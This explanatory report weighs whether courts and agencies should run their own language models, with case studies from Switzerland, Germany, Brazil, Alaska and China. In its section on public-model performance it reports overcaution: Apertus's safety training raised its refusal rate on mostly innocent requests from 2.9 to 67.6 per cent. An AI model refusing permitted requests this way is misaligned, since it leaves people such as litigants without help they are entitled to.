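# Should courts and public institutions run their own AI models for the people they serve?

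## What does it mean for a court or agency to run its own AI model?

Courts and government agencies in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) for legal work. Some systems sort incoming cases or summarise files for judges, and others answer questions from people who have no lawyer. In its *1st Report on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the judiciary*, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) counted 125 such tools by February 2025, most of them European.

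Many of the newer tools use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and private companies own the strongest of these models. A public body that wants to use one has to decide how much of it to control. It can train a model itself, adapt one that someone else released, build on a model that a company runs, or buy a finished product. Here, a court or agency has its *own model* when it controls the model, whether it trained the model, adapted it or simply runs it on its own machines. If a company keeps control of the model and the public body builds a service on top, the service is "court-run" or "agency-run", but the model is still the company's.

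### How a language model works, and how law gets into it

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a request. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Apertus, a public Swiss model, has 70 billion. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. It picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

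Training sets the weights. The developer runs text through the model, about 15 trillion tokens in the case of Apertus, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. In a shorter second phase, the developer uses examples of good replies, and people's preferences between replies, to turn the text predictor into a model that answers questions and declines some of them. A model's specification consists of what it should aim at, what it should refuse, and how it should settle conflicts between the two. Every model has one, but in some cases nobody wrote it down and it has to be inferred from the model's behaviour.

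Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so language models hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or invented. In court, the best-known example is a citation to a case that does not exist. Il Sole 24 Ore, in *Artificial intelligence*, reported a more mundane example from the Italian judiciary, where Microsoft's assistant Copilot included a nonexistent municipality while cataloguing lists of property in April 2026.

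Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, starting from a model that already works. It changes the weights, and it is far cheaper than starting from nothing. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments, collected the published figures. Training a model of 70 billion weights, such as Meta's Llama 3, took roughly 6.4 million hours of work by specialised chips. Singapore's public SEA-LION project adapted a Llama model of the same size to South-East Asian languages in about 76,000 chip-hours, a little over one per cent of that. (The chips differ, so the comparison is rough.)

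In retrieval, software searches documents that the court has chosen, such as statutes or its own guidance pages, and gives the model the passages that seem relevant to the question, with an instruction to answer from them. This does not change the model's weights.

The difference between training and retrieval matters most when the law changes. According to a paper from the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, a German state parliament, a model trained mostly on older rulings can cause problems after an amendment, because those rulings applied the old law. With retrieval, a clerk replaces the old statute in the collection, and the next answer can draw on the new one. The system can still hallucinate, because the search can miss the relevant passage or the model can misstate a passage the search found.

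### Four degrees of ownership

The four options differ in who controls the data used to train the model or supplied to it in use, the model's weights, the standing instructions the operator puts before every user's request, the timing of updates, and the records of users' requests and the model's answers.

| Degree | Data | Weights | Instructions | Updates | Records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
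| Training from scratch | The public body chooses all of it | The body holds them | The body writes them | The body decides, and pays for each retraining | The body can keep all of them |
| Adapting an open-weight model | The body chooses only the data for the adaptation | The body holds its own copy | The body writes them | The body decides, but waits for others to release a better base | The body can keep all of them |
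| Building on a company's remote model | The body chooses the documents for retrieval | The company holds them | The body writes its own, on top of what the company built in | The company decides | The body can keep its own; the company's handling depends on the contract |
| Buying a finished product | The company chooses, though the body may add files | The company holds them | Mostly the company's, with some settings | The company decides | Whatever the contract provides |

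The Dutch model GPT-NL shows what training from scratch involves. TNO, a public research organisation, built it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), on the Dutch government's site Digital Government, reports that the training data comes only from sources whose owners gave explicit permission. *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026), in Computer Weekly, put the budget at €13.5 million and the team at around 25 people. Although the team chose all the training data, it cannot quickly remove a text from the model. Publishers who licensed their articles can withdraw them, but the team acknowledges that it cannot retrain the model on demand, so a publisher that leaves continues to be paid until the next version comes out.

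A court or agency that adapts an existing model starts with an open-weight one, whose weights anybody can download, run and alter. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) calls a model fully transparent only if its developer also publishes the training data and the pipeline, meaning everything else needed to understand how the model was made. Lu and colleagues note that most models called open-source are only open-weight. A court that adapts one therefore inherits whatever the original developer put in, and may be unable to find out what that was.

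The German states of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have taken this route with the GSJ, a generative language model for their judges. The Technical University of Munich, which develops it, explains on its project page *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)* that court files hold personal data too sensitive to send to an outside provider's remote model. By April 2026, according to *Wie ist der aktuelle Stand bei KI-Themen in der Justiz NRW?* (2026) from North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry, about 10,000 real files on traffic and tenancy disputes were available, and six law graduates were marking them up in the order in which a German civil judge works through a case. Training of the GSJ itself had not begun because the developers first had to verify the software that removes names from the files, but they had shown a prototype running on an unadapted open-weight model.

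A court or agency that runs an open-weight model unaltered also counts as running its own model. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, concentrates on open-weight models because public bodies can run them in their own data centres. Its reference case was KIPITZ, the application through which Germany's federal IT provider offers language models to the administration.

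At the third degree, the model runs on a company's computers, and the public body's software sends it requests over a network. The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a court-run chatbot about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's estate, works this way. The state's courts developed it with the legal technology company LawDroid, and it retrieves information from the court's existing content, as Thomson Reuters explained before the launch. The courts released it in January 2026 after a string of delays, which its managers discussed on the podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026). A court in this position writes the instructions and owns the documents, but the provider can change the model. The large commercial providers replace or retire model versions within months to about a year, according to Lu and colleagues. As a middle option, some sell a dedicated copy of the model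 whose version stays fixed and which can run in a government-approved cloud.

Italian judges use Copilot, a finished product, through the justice ministry's account. Beck-Chat and juris-KI, research assistants from two German legal publishers, are also finished products. The courts of North Rhine-Westphalia were trying them out in the spring of 2026, while the GSJ was still in preparation. One court system can therefore be at several of these degrees at once, so whether a court should run its own model has to be asked task by task.

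### Who uses the system, and for what

An AI system can be judge-facing, serving judges and court staff, or public-facing, serving litigants, people claiming benefits and anyone else who comes to the state with a legal question. The OECD's *AI in Government* reports judge-facing systems in Argentina, Brazil, France and several other countries, where courts use AI to route cases, summarise rulings and manage records, and a public-facing chatbot in Portugal that explains the law in plain language.

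The tasks range from sorting files, through legal research and drafting, to advising the public and deciding cases, in order of how serious an error would be. Misplacing a file wastes time, and somebody will probably notice. A missed precedent or a bad paragraph in a draft can affect a judgment, but a judge has a chance to catch it first.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, set out a similar ranking in *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Resolution 615 classes four uses as low-risk, provided that a human supervises: grouping cases, summarising documents, searching for relevant precedents and drafting supporting texts. Weighing evidence and concluding how a rule applies to the facts of a case are high-risk. No court may let a model decide by itself, and the judge remains fully responsible for the ruling.

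Drafting is low-risk if the judge has settled the outcome and the software writes it up on the judge's instructions, but high-risk if the software proposes the outcome. The text might be identical in both cases, so the classification depends on whether the judge had reached a view before reading it. A judge who had not may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

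Under Resolution 615, the tasks a model may be used for also depend on who owns it. Brazilian judges may use commercial language models for low-risk work, under conditions, but the CNJ bars them from using any model that is private or external to the judiciary for high-risk tasks.

Answering the public's questions is on neither of the resolution's two lists. It ranks above drafting here because no official reads the answer before someone acts on it. A tenant who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer may never reach a judge. One could argue for the opposite order, since a judgment is binding, unlike a chatbot's answer.

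### Information and advice

Courts have long distinguished legal information, which states what the law and procedure are, from legal advice, which tells a person what to do in their own case. The Alaska Court System applies this distinction to its chatbot on the page *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. AVA can explain the types of probate case and the duties of a personal representative (the person who settles the estate), and it can identify useful court forms. It cannot tell users what to do, predict what will happen in their case, or review a will or a completed form. It answers only from the court's webpages and links to them, and the court asks users to check those pages because AVA may make mistakes. The court keeps a transcript of questions and answers, and may let outside organisations audit them.

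Some questions clearly ask for information, such as "What does a personal representative do?", and others clearly ask for advice, such as "Should I agree to be one, given my brother's debts?" Most fall between the two. Pointing a person to the right form requires knowing something about their situation, and a recommendation based on someone's situation begins to look like advice. Court clerks face this difficulty too, but a chatbot faces it thousands of times, with nobody present to notice that the user has misunderstood.

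The alternative for many of these users is a general-purpose chatbot. Many people without a lawyer already rely on one, according to *AI tools, self-represented litigants & the future of access to justice*, from the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC).

### Developer and deployer

The developer builds a system, or has it built under its own name, and the deployer puts it to use. When the Italian judiciary uses Copilot, Microsoft is clearly the developer and the judiciary is a deployer. The roles are harder to tell apart when a court puts its own name on a system that someone else built. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes the Litigant Portal, which the American non-profit Free Law Project is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. The portal helps people without a lawyer prepare court forms, and it includes an optional AI assistant that works from content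 the court provides. It carries the court's name and branding so that users know it comes from their court.

Article 4 of Brazil's Resolution 615 counts as a developer any person or body, including a public one, that develops or commissions an AI system to offer under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A Brazilian court that hired a company to build its entire chatbot would still be the developer. The CNJ also requires an impact assessment of every high-risk system from the court that developed it or contracted for it, so buying a system does not release a court from the main duties. Under such a rule, AVA would count as the Alaska courts' own product, whoever owns the underlying model.

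The best-known AI systems in courts serve judges. VICTOR sorts appeals and MARIA drafts texts at Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, and SUPACE gathers facts and law for judges of India's Supreme Court. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) describes Faxin, the first proprietary model of China's Supreme People's Court, introduced in November 2024. Most of the evidence on how such systems treat the public therefore comes from chatbots, such as MyCity, New York City's assistant for business owners, which gave wrong answers about the city's own laws. The Netherlands is trying something closer to a public institution's own model serving people directly. According to Computer Weekly, one GPT-NL pilot will test whether the model improves Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use and that handled close to 70,000 conversations in 2024.

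Three problems arise when the state is the developer. The first is neutrality, because the state is often a party to the disputes its model would help settle, and it may serve some users better than others. The second is values, because somebody has to choose the model's specification for people who disagree about what it should contain. The third is responsibility for errors, because a person harmed by a wrong answer may have to seek compensation from the state that built the model, in that state's own courts.

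## Why would a public body want its own model?

Advocates of public models give six main reasons. People without lawyers already take their questions to commercial chatbots. Courts should not depend on companies, or on the government of the day. Case files are confidential. A public body owes people more openness than a company does. Commercial models may be weak in local law and local languages, and their owners can raise prices or withdraw a model without notice.

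Not all of these reasons require a public body to own its model. A court worried that people get bad legal answers from ChatGPT can offer a better service using a company's model, as Alaska's courts do. A court worried about confidentiality should run the model on its own machines, but it can download an existing one. Only openness about the training data requires a model that somebody trained openly from the start.

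### People without lawyers already ask a chatbot

US federal courts record whether each party has a lawyer, so their data are a good source on self-representation before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of cases had a party without a lawyer. The share was 11.6 per cent in fiscal 2022 and 11.4 per cent in 2023, then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. There were 41,490 such cases in 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 cases in 2026 by May, ahead of the 2025 pace.

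Several details suggest that AI is behind the rise. It is steep in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where writing the complaint is much of the work, and almost absent in patent and securities cases. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector over a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It wrongly flagged one of the 800 written before ChatGPT, and the share of complaints it flagged rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in early 2026.

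None of this proves that AI caused the rise. Everybody got access to the chatbots at the same time, so there is no comparison group without access, and Shah and Levy say they do not identify a causal effect. Even when the detector shows that a plaintiff used AI to write a complaint, that person might have sued without it.

In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used something closer to a control group, comparing ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 federal districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The comparison rules out causes that affected both groups equally, but not those that affected only people outside prison, such as changes in what lawyers charge them. AI probably explains part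 of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

It is unclear whether the chatbots helped these plaintiffs. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked at complaints written without a court form and flagged those whose style resembled AI text. The flagged complaints cited more law than the others, yet courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, against 53.6 per cent of the rest, and they won no more often. AI drafting may not be the cause, since people with weaker claims may be more likely to use AI. Either way, courts have more to process. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases were adding 158 per cent more entries to each court's docket in their first six months than the earlier average.

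Federal courts also handle only a small share of US cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites estimates that about three-quarters of the twenty million cases filed in US state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts because procedure there is simpler, but their data do not cover those courts.

Courts therefore have a reason to offer something better than an unsupervised chatbot. In *The tool isn't the problem* (Butler, 2026), Zach Zarnow, director of Scale Justice, warns that courts which don't compete for people's attention cede ground and make more work for themselves later. However, the article's remedies are plain-language forms, guided interviews, process maps and lists of common questions, none of which requires a language model, let alone the court's own.

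### Apertus, Albert and the German project

Switzerland's Apertus is the most ambitious public model in Europe. ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal institute of technology in Lausanne) and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. For version 1.5, released in July 2026, the developers continued training the existing models instead of starting again, and added images and audio (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The main runs took about 2 million chip-hours, and the whole project was allocated 9 million. The wider programme behind Apertus has 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutes that includes both universities (EPFL, *Swiss AI Initiative*).

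Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded four million times and that its team knows of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, and according to CSCS (2026), a Basel news outlet uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Neither Ibrahim nor CSCS names a court among the users. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

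France's Albert and the German GSJ have more modest training goals. DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, introduced Albert in 2024. It adapted open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and tested the result with staff at France Services, the counters where people get help with official paperwork. Staff read Albert's suggestions before answering visitors, so it was more a tool for officials than a public chatbot.

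The GSJ also builds on a model that someone else trained. By April 2026 the GSJ's own training had not begun, so there was nothing finished to compare with a commercial product.

### Independence and confidentiality

A judge who uses a company's model accepts some of the company's choices. The court's instructions are added on top of the company's, and if the company updates the model, similar cases a month apart can get different summaries. Because of this concern, Brazil's National Council of Justice has barred models that are private or external to the judiciary from high-risk tasks such as weighing evidence.

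A Brazilian court that wants help with those tasks needs a model that belongs to the judiciary, which strengthens the case for Brazil's courts to build their own language model. How much they would have to build depends on what "external" means. If a downloaded model is no longer external once a court runs it on its own machines, adapting one is enough. If the model's origin counts, the judiciary would have to train one from scratch, which would take roughly a hundred times as much computing, according to figures Lu and colleagues collected.

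Courts rarely have the engineers and computers for either, so another part of the state tends to do the work. Justice ministries are behind the GSJ, and Albert came from the executive. Replacing a vendor this way can leave a court more dependent on ministers, who are not supposed to influence its rulings. Universities are more independent of government but have their own constraints. While Xu and colleagues were training Apertus 1.5, another project needed the entire supercomputer for about two weeks, and training continued in night and weekend slots. The best protection is for the court to keep its own copy of the weights and decide when to replace it, because a ministry that offers the same model as a remote service can change it as easily as a company can.

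Confidentiality is the more practical argument. Court files contain medical records, addresses of people in hiding and the names of children. A public body may need few resources to keep such documents in-house, as Ticino shows. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, a local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for the canton. Ibrahim reports that the migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages. Even the large model no longer needs a data centre. In tests before the release of version 1.5, engineers at OnPrem.ai compressed its 70 billion weights to run on a single graphics chip with 96 gigabytes of memory.

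However, some companies will run a dedicated copy of their model in a government-approved cloud, and the security of a court's own servers depends on the staff who maintain them. For a public-facing system, privacy can even be a reason to use a company's model. A tenant who asks a court's chatbot about arrears, or a migrant who asks about an expired permit, leaves a record with the state, and someone in a dispute with the state may prefer to leave that record with a company.

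### Openness, local knowledge and stable access

A citizen who asks why a court's assistant answers as it does is owed a fuller explanation than a company's customer. Apertus allows about as full an explanation as any large model does. Xu and colleagues have published its weights, training data, code and charter, which sets out the principles the model should follow. A public body that disagrees with a principle can see which one to change and retrain the model. Xu and colleagues also report how well each version follows the charter. The large model's score rose from 41.7 to 72.2 per cent over the later stages of training. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment of the summary of training data, gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, although its general information section scored only 48 for clarity.

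Openness does not make a model fair or fully explain its behavior. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that Apertus reproduces biases already present in the large commercial systems. Apertus 1.5 also sometimes tells users that another company made it. Xu and colleagues checked the data from the later stage of training and found no text that would teach it to say this. They suspect that the web pages and published examples they used contained other models' output, but they cannot be certain, even with access to every dataset.

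A public body can also own a model and keep it closed. Some closure looks unavoidable for the GSJ, because its developers cannot publish the court files they train on, and a file may identify somebody even with the names removed. The more confidential cases a model is trained on, the less of its training the public can inspect. Apertus avoids this conflict by using only public data, which somewhat lowers its quality. AI Singapore chose Apertus as one base for its South-East Asian models because of its openness, but AI Singapore's Leslie Teo told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data, which hurts performance.

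One argument for a public model is that commercial developers train mostly on English and have little reason to care about Romansh or the legal procedure of a small canton. About 40 per cent of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English. Artificialy, a company that sells Apertus systems and so has a stake in promoting the model, says it often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages.

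The evidence on knowledge about Switzerland points the other way. Xu and colleagues report results on SwitzerlandQA, a test of questions about the country. The large Apertus 1.5 answered 69.8 per cent correctly, compared with 74.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, and 77.8 per cent for Google's Gemma 4, which has fewer than half as many weights. A stronger general model seems to learn more about a small country than a weaker one whose developers cared about that country. This may not hold for local law, which SwitzerlandQA does not test in any depth, but a court can supply the statutes by retrieval whichever model it uses. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) says that the Swiss programme is exploring a specialised legal model.

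Prices and access are the last of the six reasons. A company can retire a model within months, and the replacement may behave differently. The Zurich digital agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions from the city's official website, and it used three OpenAI models in the summer of 2026. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that the older OpenAI model scored 6 out of 6 on the question "Wer bist du?" ("Who are you?"), while its newest replacement scored 1. Liip chose to upgrade, but a court would have had to switch if its provider had retired the old model.

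A court that holds a model's weights cannot lose access to the model, because nobody can withdraw the copy it already has. That does not make the model cheap to use. Liip paid roughly four times as much per token for Apertus, hosted by a Swiss provider, as for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A public model also needs continued funding. Ibrahim notes that Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and that this allocation is open to debate.

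### A public model may be worse than what people already have free

Suppose a court puts its own model on its website. A person facing eviction can ask that model or a free commercial one. If the commercial answer is better, the court has spent public money to give people worse help, and some people would trust the worse answer because it came from the court.

There is good reason to expect a gap in performance. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering academic and professional subjects, including law, the large Apertus 1.5 scored 56.4 per cent and Gemma 4 scored 84.8. On short factual questions, without retrieval, Apertus answered falsely about 60 per cent of the time, answered correctly 23 per cent of the time, and otherwise declined. Safety training also raised its refusal rate from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent on a set of requests that resemble harmful ones but are mostly innocent. Some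 of those requests deserve a refusal, but a court's users ask about violence, drugs and weapons for ordinary reasons, and a model this cautious could turn many of them away.

Liip's test is closer to what a public body would deploy. It ran ZüriCityGPT in two versions, one on Apertus 1.5 and one on GPT-5.6 Luna, both answering from the same city documents. Over a few weeks of real traffic, Liip's automatic scoring rated 59 per cent of the Apertus answers as good, against 87 per cent for Luna. Even the older, cheaper OpenAI model that the main version had used until June reached 70 per cent. The most worrying result for a court is probably the one on faithfulness, meaning how closely an answer sticks to the source documents, where Apertus scored 0.56 and Luna 0.84.

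The two versions differed in more than the model. To hold down the cost, Liip gave the Apertus version a weaker search component and half as much text from the documents. When asked who the mayor is, the Apertus version declined to answer because its search had not found the page with the name, while the Luna version answered correctly. Liip put the same 20 questions to both versions, and Luna did better on six, Apertus did better on two, and 12 were ties. The questions were also more about waste collection and the zoo than about law. Some of the gap comes from the software around the model, and a city could close that part without changing the model's weights.

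Markovich (2026) says in *Scaling Justice* that the strongest general models now routinely outperform expensive legal chatbots built only a year or two earlier. She directs a trade association for justice technology and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible given how fast the models have improved. It would apply to commercial legal chatbots as much as to a state's. Commercial models have limits too. Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2026 evaluation in which the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of complex legal work. But those tasks resemble a law firm's work, and someone who wants to know which form to file needs much less from a model.

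Adapting an open-weight model answers the objection in some situations, most clearly when the free chatbot was never an option. A judge is not allowed to paste a sealed file into ChatGPT, and Ticino's migration office has good reason not to paste in a passport. The alternative there is doing the work by hand, so the model only has to be good enough to save time after somebody has checked its output. Translation suits this well because a bilingual official can compare the result with the original.

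Adapting an existing model can also work when the answer lies in a limited set of documents and the model mainly has to find and restate it. The court can then choose the strongest base model it can download. Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 would start well ahead of Apertus, the public model, on most tests, but the court would give up openness about the training data. It would also have to repeat the adaptation as better base models appear, but it could afford that, whereas it could not afford to rebuild a whole model every year.

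Adaptation does much less for an open-ended public chatbot. People will ask it anything, and they can leave at any moment for a free competitor that improves every few months. A court's advantages there are its own forms, deadlines and local rules, kept up to date by people who know them, and it can give these to a company's model as easily as to its own. A court that wants its own model for this use has to show that independence or privacy is worth the loss in quality to the person asking, and it should first measure that loss on its own users' questions.

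## What has China built in its smart courts?

China's judiciary started building AI for its judges long before language models arrived. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) found that Chinese courts already led the world in using automated analysis to standardise rulings and monitor judges. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), the country's highest court, now has its own language model.

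*Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts* (Papagianneas and Junius, 2023) describes a smart court as one whose staff use technology to do their work and serve the public, in a courthouse or online. The programme grew out of a crisis of credibility around 2012, when courts were politically weak and often failed people who tried to assert their rights. Reforms from 2014 onwards aimed to make judging more professional and consistent, and software suited both aims. The name "smart courts" may be falling out of use, as the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report has a section on "digital courts", according to Zhu (2026), *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*.

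### From digitised files to similar cases

The early work was mostly digitisation. Courts moved filing and the delivery of documents online, and in 2017 Hangzhou opened an internet court that handles cases entirely online. Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018. The three courts dealt with 70,635 cases in 2023, according to CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*, a state media report. The SPC had also been publishing rulings on the website China Judgments Online since 2013, which gave developers data to train software on.

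Similar-case recommendation was one of the first uses. The software extracts the basic facts from the documents in a case file and searches past judgments for similar cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes a version in Inner Mongolia that reportedly searches more than 120 million judgments. It gives the judge a report with similar cases, the relevant legal provisions and any other cases involving the same parties.

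Chinese judges apply statutes and may not cite an earlier ruling as the basis for a decision, but Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found in an experiment that earlier rulings significantly influenced how they decided a realistic case. The judges typically read the precedents before the statutes and spent more time on them, yet rarely mentioned them. The software's choice of cases can therefore affect a ruling without being mentioned in the judgment, and the losing party has no way to argue that it chose badly.

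Most courts reportedly have such tools. According to the *Report on Informatization Development of Chinese Courts* (2023), cited by Sprick, over 97 per cent of courts used automatic case recommendation, 91 per cent used smart sentencing tools and 98 per cent used generative AI. These are shares of courts, so a court where a few judges tried the software may count the same as one where everybody uses it daily. The generative AI figure must include much simpler uses than drafting judgments, because Shenzhen's courts, arguably the first in the world to use a language model systematically for that, only started in 2024.

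### Sentencing tools and the 206 system

Sentencing software is older than the smart-court programme. A district court in Zibo, Shandong province, introduced a program in 2006. In a more recent version, a judge in a drunk-driving case selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software shows the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge can disregard it.

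In Jiangsu province the software also checks judges' sentences. The high court's platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates how far the actual sentence departs from it. If the deviation exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. For example, if it predicted 20 months and the judge imposed 30, the 50 per cent deviation would trigger a warning at a threshold of, say, 30 per cent. The prediction is based on what other judges have done, so a warning means that the sentence is unusual, though it may still be right.

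Shanghai's "206" system covers much more of a criminal case. The city's high court developed it with the AI company iFlytek, and more than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to build in. Its first function was checking evidence. The software looks for each piece of evidence that a type of case requires, and it was also meant to find contradictions, as Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China’s Legal System?* (2017) reported while Shanghai's courts were testing it. A Shanghai police officer said in 2019 that the software made it impossible to fabricate or omit evidence. The claim about omission is believable because software can easily detect a missing document, but a false statement that fits the rest of the file would probably pass.

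The system also recommends sentences. It extracts the statutory punishment range, the benchmark, the circumstances of the offence and the announced sentence from past cases, and learns how they relate. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that the system considers more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. If past judges were harsher towards people without jobs, the software can learn to be harsher towards them too.

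Wu and Lin used data from Shanghai's prosecution service to compare cases handled with and without the system. Cases with AI assistance took 23 per cent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its support, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it. This is some of the best evidence on any Chinese court system, but it doesn't establish that the sentences were better. Prosecutors may have used the software more in straightforward cases. Judges can also consult 206, so some of the higher acceptance rate may come from prosecutors and judges reading the same recommendation.

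In Wu and Lin's fieldwork, however, prosecutors who saw the recommended number first found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts might have justified it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Prosecutors may also show the prediction to a suspect while negotiating a guilty plea, and 87 per cent of criminal cases in China now go through the procedure that offers leniency for pleading guilty. Defence lawyers cannot use the system or challenge its algorithms, and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it. The companies that supply the technology treat the algorithms as trade secrets, so a court can be unable to explain a result to a defendant even if it commissioned the system and its own officials worked on it.

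### Faxin, the court's own language model

The SPC presented its language model, Faxin, on 15 November 2024. The model shares its name with a legal search platform that the court's publishing house, the People's Court Press, launched in 2016. According to Xinhua's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024), the model draws on 320 million documents containing 3.67 trillion Chinese characters in total.

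Sprick identifies four sources for the training data:

- China Judgments Online, with almost 160 million decisions.
- The People's Court Case Database, a selection of edited cases that the SPC opened to the public in February 2024. It held 5,040 cases by July 2025, according to China Daily's *Online archive enhances public's legal awareness* (2025).
- The older Faxin platform, with laws, other official documents, cases and academic writing.
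- The Legal Answers Net, an internal service where court staff get guidance on applying the law.

China Judgments Online, the largest of these, has gaps. Courts uploaded 19.2 million rulings to it in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023 (South China Morning Post, *China's top court launches new database of verdicts*). Uploads recovered to nearly 11 million in 2025, when courts concluded 36.2 million matters, though not every matter ends in a publishable ruling. Lim and Akdemir (2026) point out in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that courts may leave out controversial cases, so a model trained on the published rulings would learn from a screened sample. The Supreme People's Court could fill the gaps from a separate database that only court staff can search, but outsiders would then know even less about the model's training data.

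The press managed the project. A language-processing laboratory at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a company with roots in the university, did the technical work. ModelBest's investors include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and the state-owned liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. Sprick says that Faxin is built on MiniCPM and that MiniCPM is based on Alibaba's Qwen. This is unconfirmed, because the official launch reports do not identify a base model. If Sprick is right, the SPC adapted an existing model, as the German GSJ project plans to do.

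Judges and court staff are the main users. The press promised a search assistant for other legal professionals, at first as a pilot. Xinhua quoted an editor at the press as saying that members of the public could use the model to get advice on their own cases, but China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024) said that this would come after more training. In September 2025 the Oxford Institute still described the public service as a plan.

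How the SPC tested Faxin is unknown, and no Faxin results are available for LawBench, a suitable test developed by a team led by a laboratory at Nanjing University. LawBench measures whether a model can remember, understand and apply legal knowledge, partly with questions from China's judicial examination. Other models did remarkably well at predicting sentences and calculating criminal damages, but much worse at citing the specific article of a law or applying it accurately.

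That pattern matters for a court because a judgment needs to identify the provision that justifies the sentence. A model can predict sentences well by reproducing what judges usually do, without being able to identify that provision.

### The Shenzhen system

Shenzhen's courts were running their own system before the SPC introduced Faxin. The most detailed account comes from Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty judges and developers in 2024. He described the project in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began work with an AI company in 2023 and released eleven judges from their other duties to act, in effect, as product managers. The system went live on 28 June 2024.

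The developers fine-tuned a leading Chinese language model on statutes, judgments, legal scholarship and material from the Legal Answers Net. The Oxford Institute instead says the foundation is the SPC's model. Both accounts may be right, because the developers have updated the underlying model since the launch.

The system reads the claim, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts and identifies what the parties disagree about. It then suggests questions for the hearing, which the court considers most useful for inexperienced judges. Its main function is to draft the reasoning of the judgment after the judge reaches a preliminary decision. The judge then revises the draft. Brazil's Resolution 615 would class this as low-risk drafting.

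Liu considers the risk of hallucination very low. The system retrieves statutes from an official database, and Chinese judgments do not rely on precedents, so it has little reason to cite a case that might not exist. Liu bases this view on his interviews, not on a count of errors. His view is compatible with the poor LawBench results. Retrieval gives the model the exact wording of an article, but choosing the right article and applying it to the facts remain difficult.

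Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reported that each judge at the Shenzhen court handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, or about three per working day. That was 249 more than in 2024, an increase of 50 per cent.

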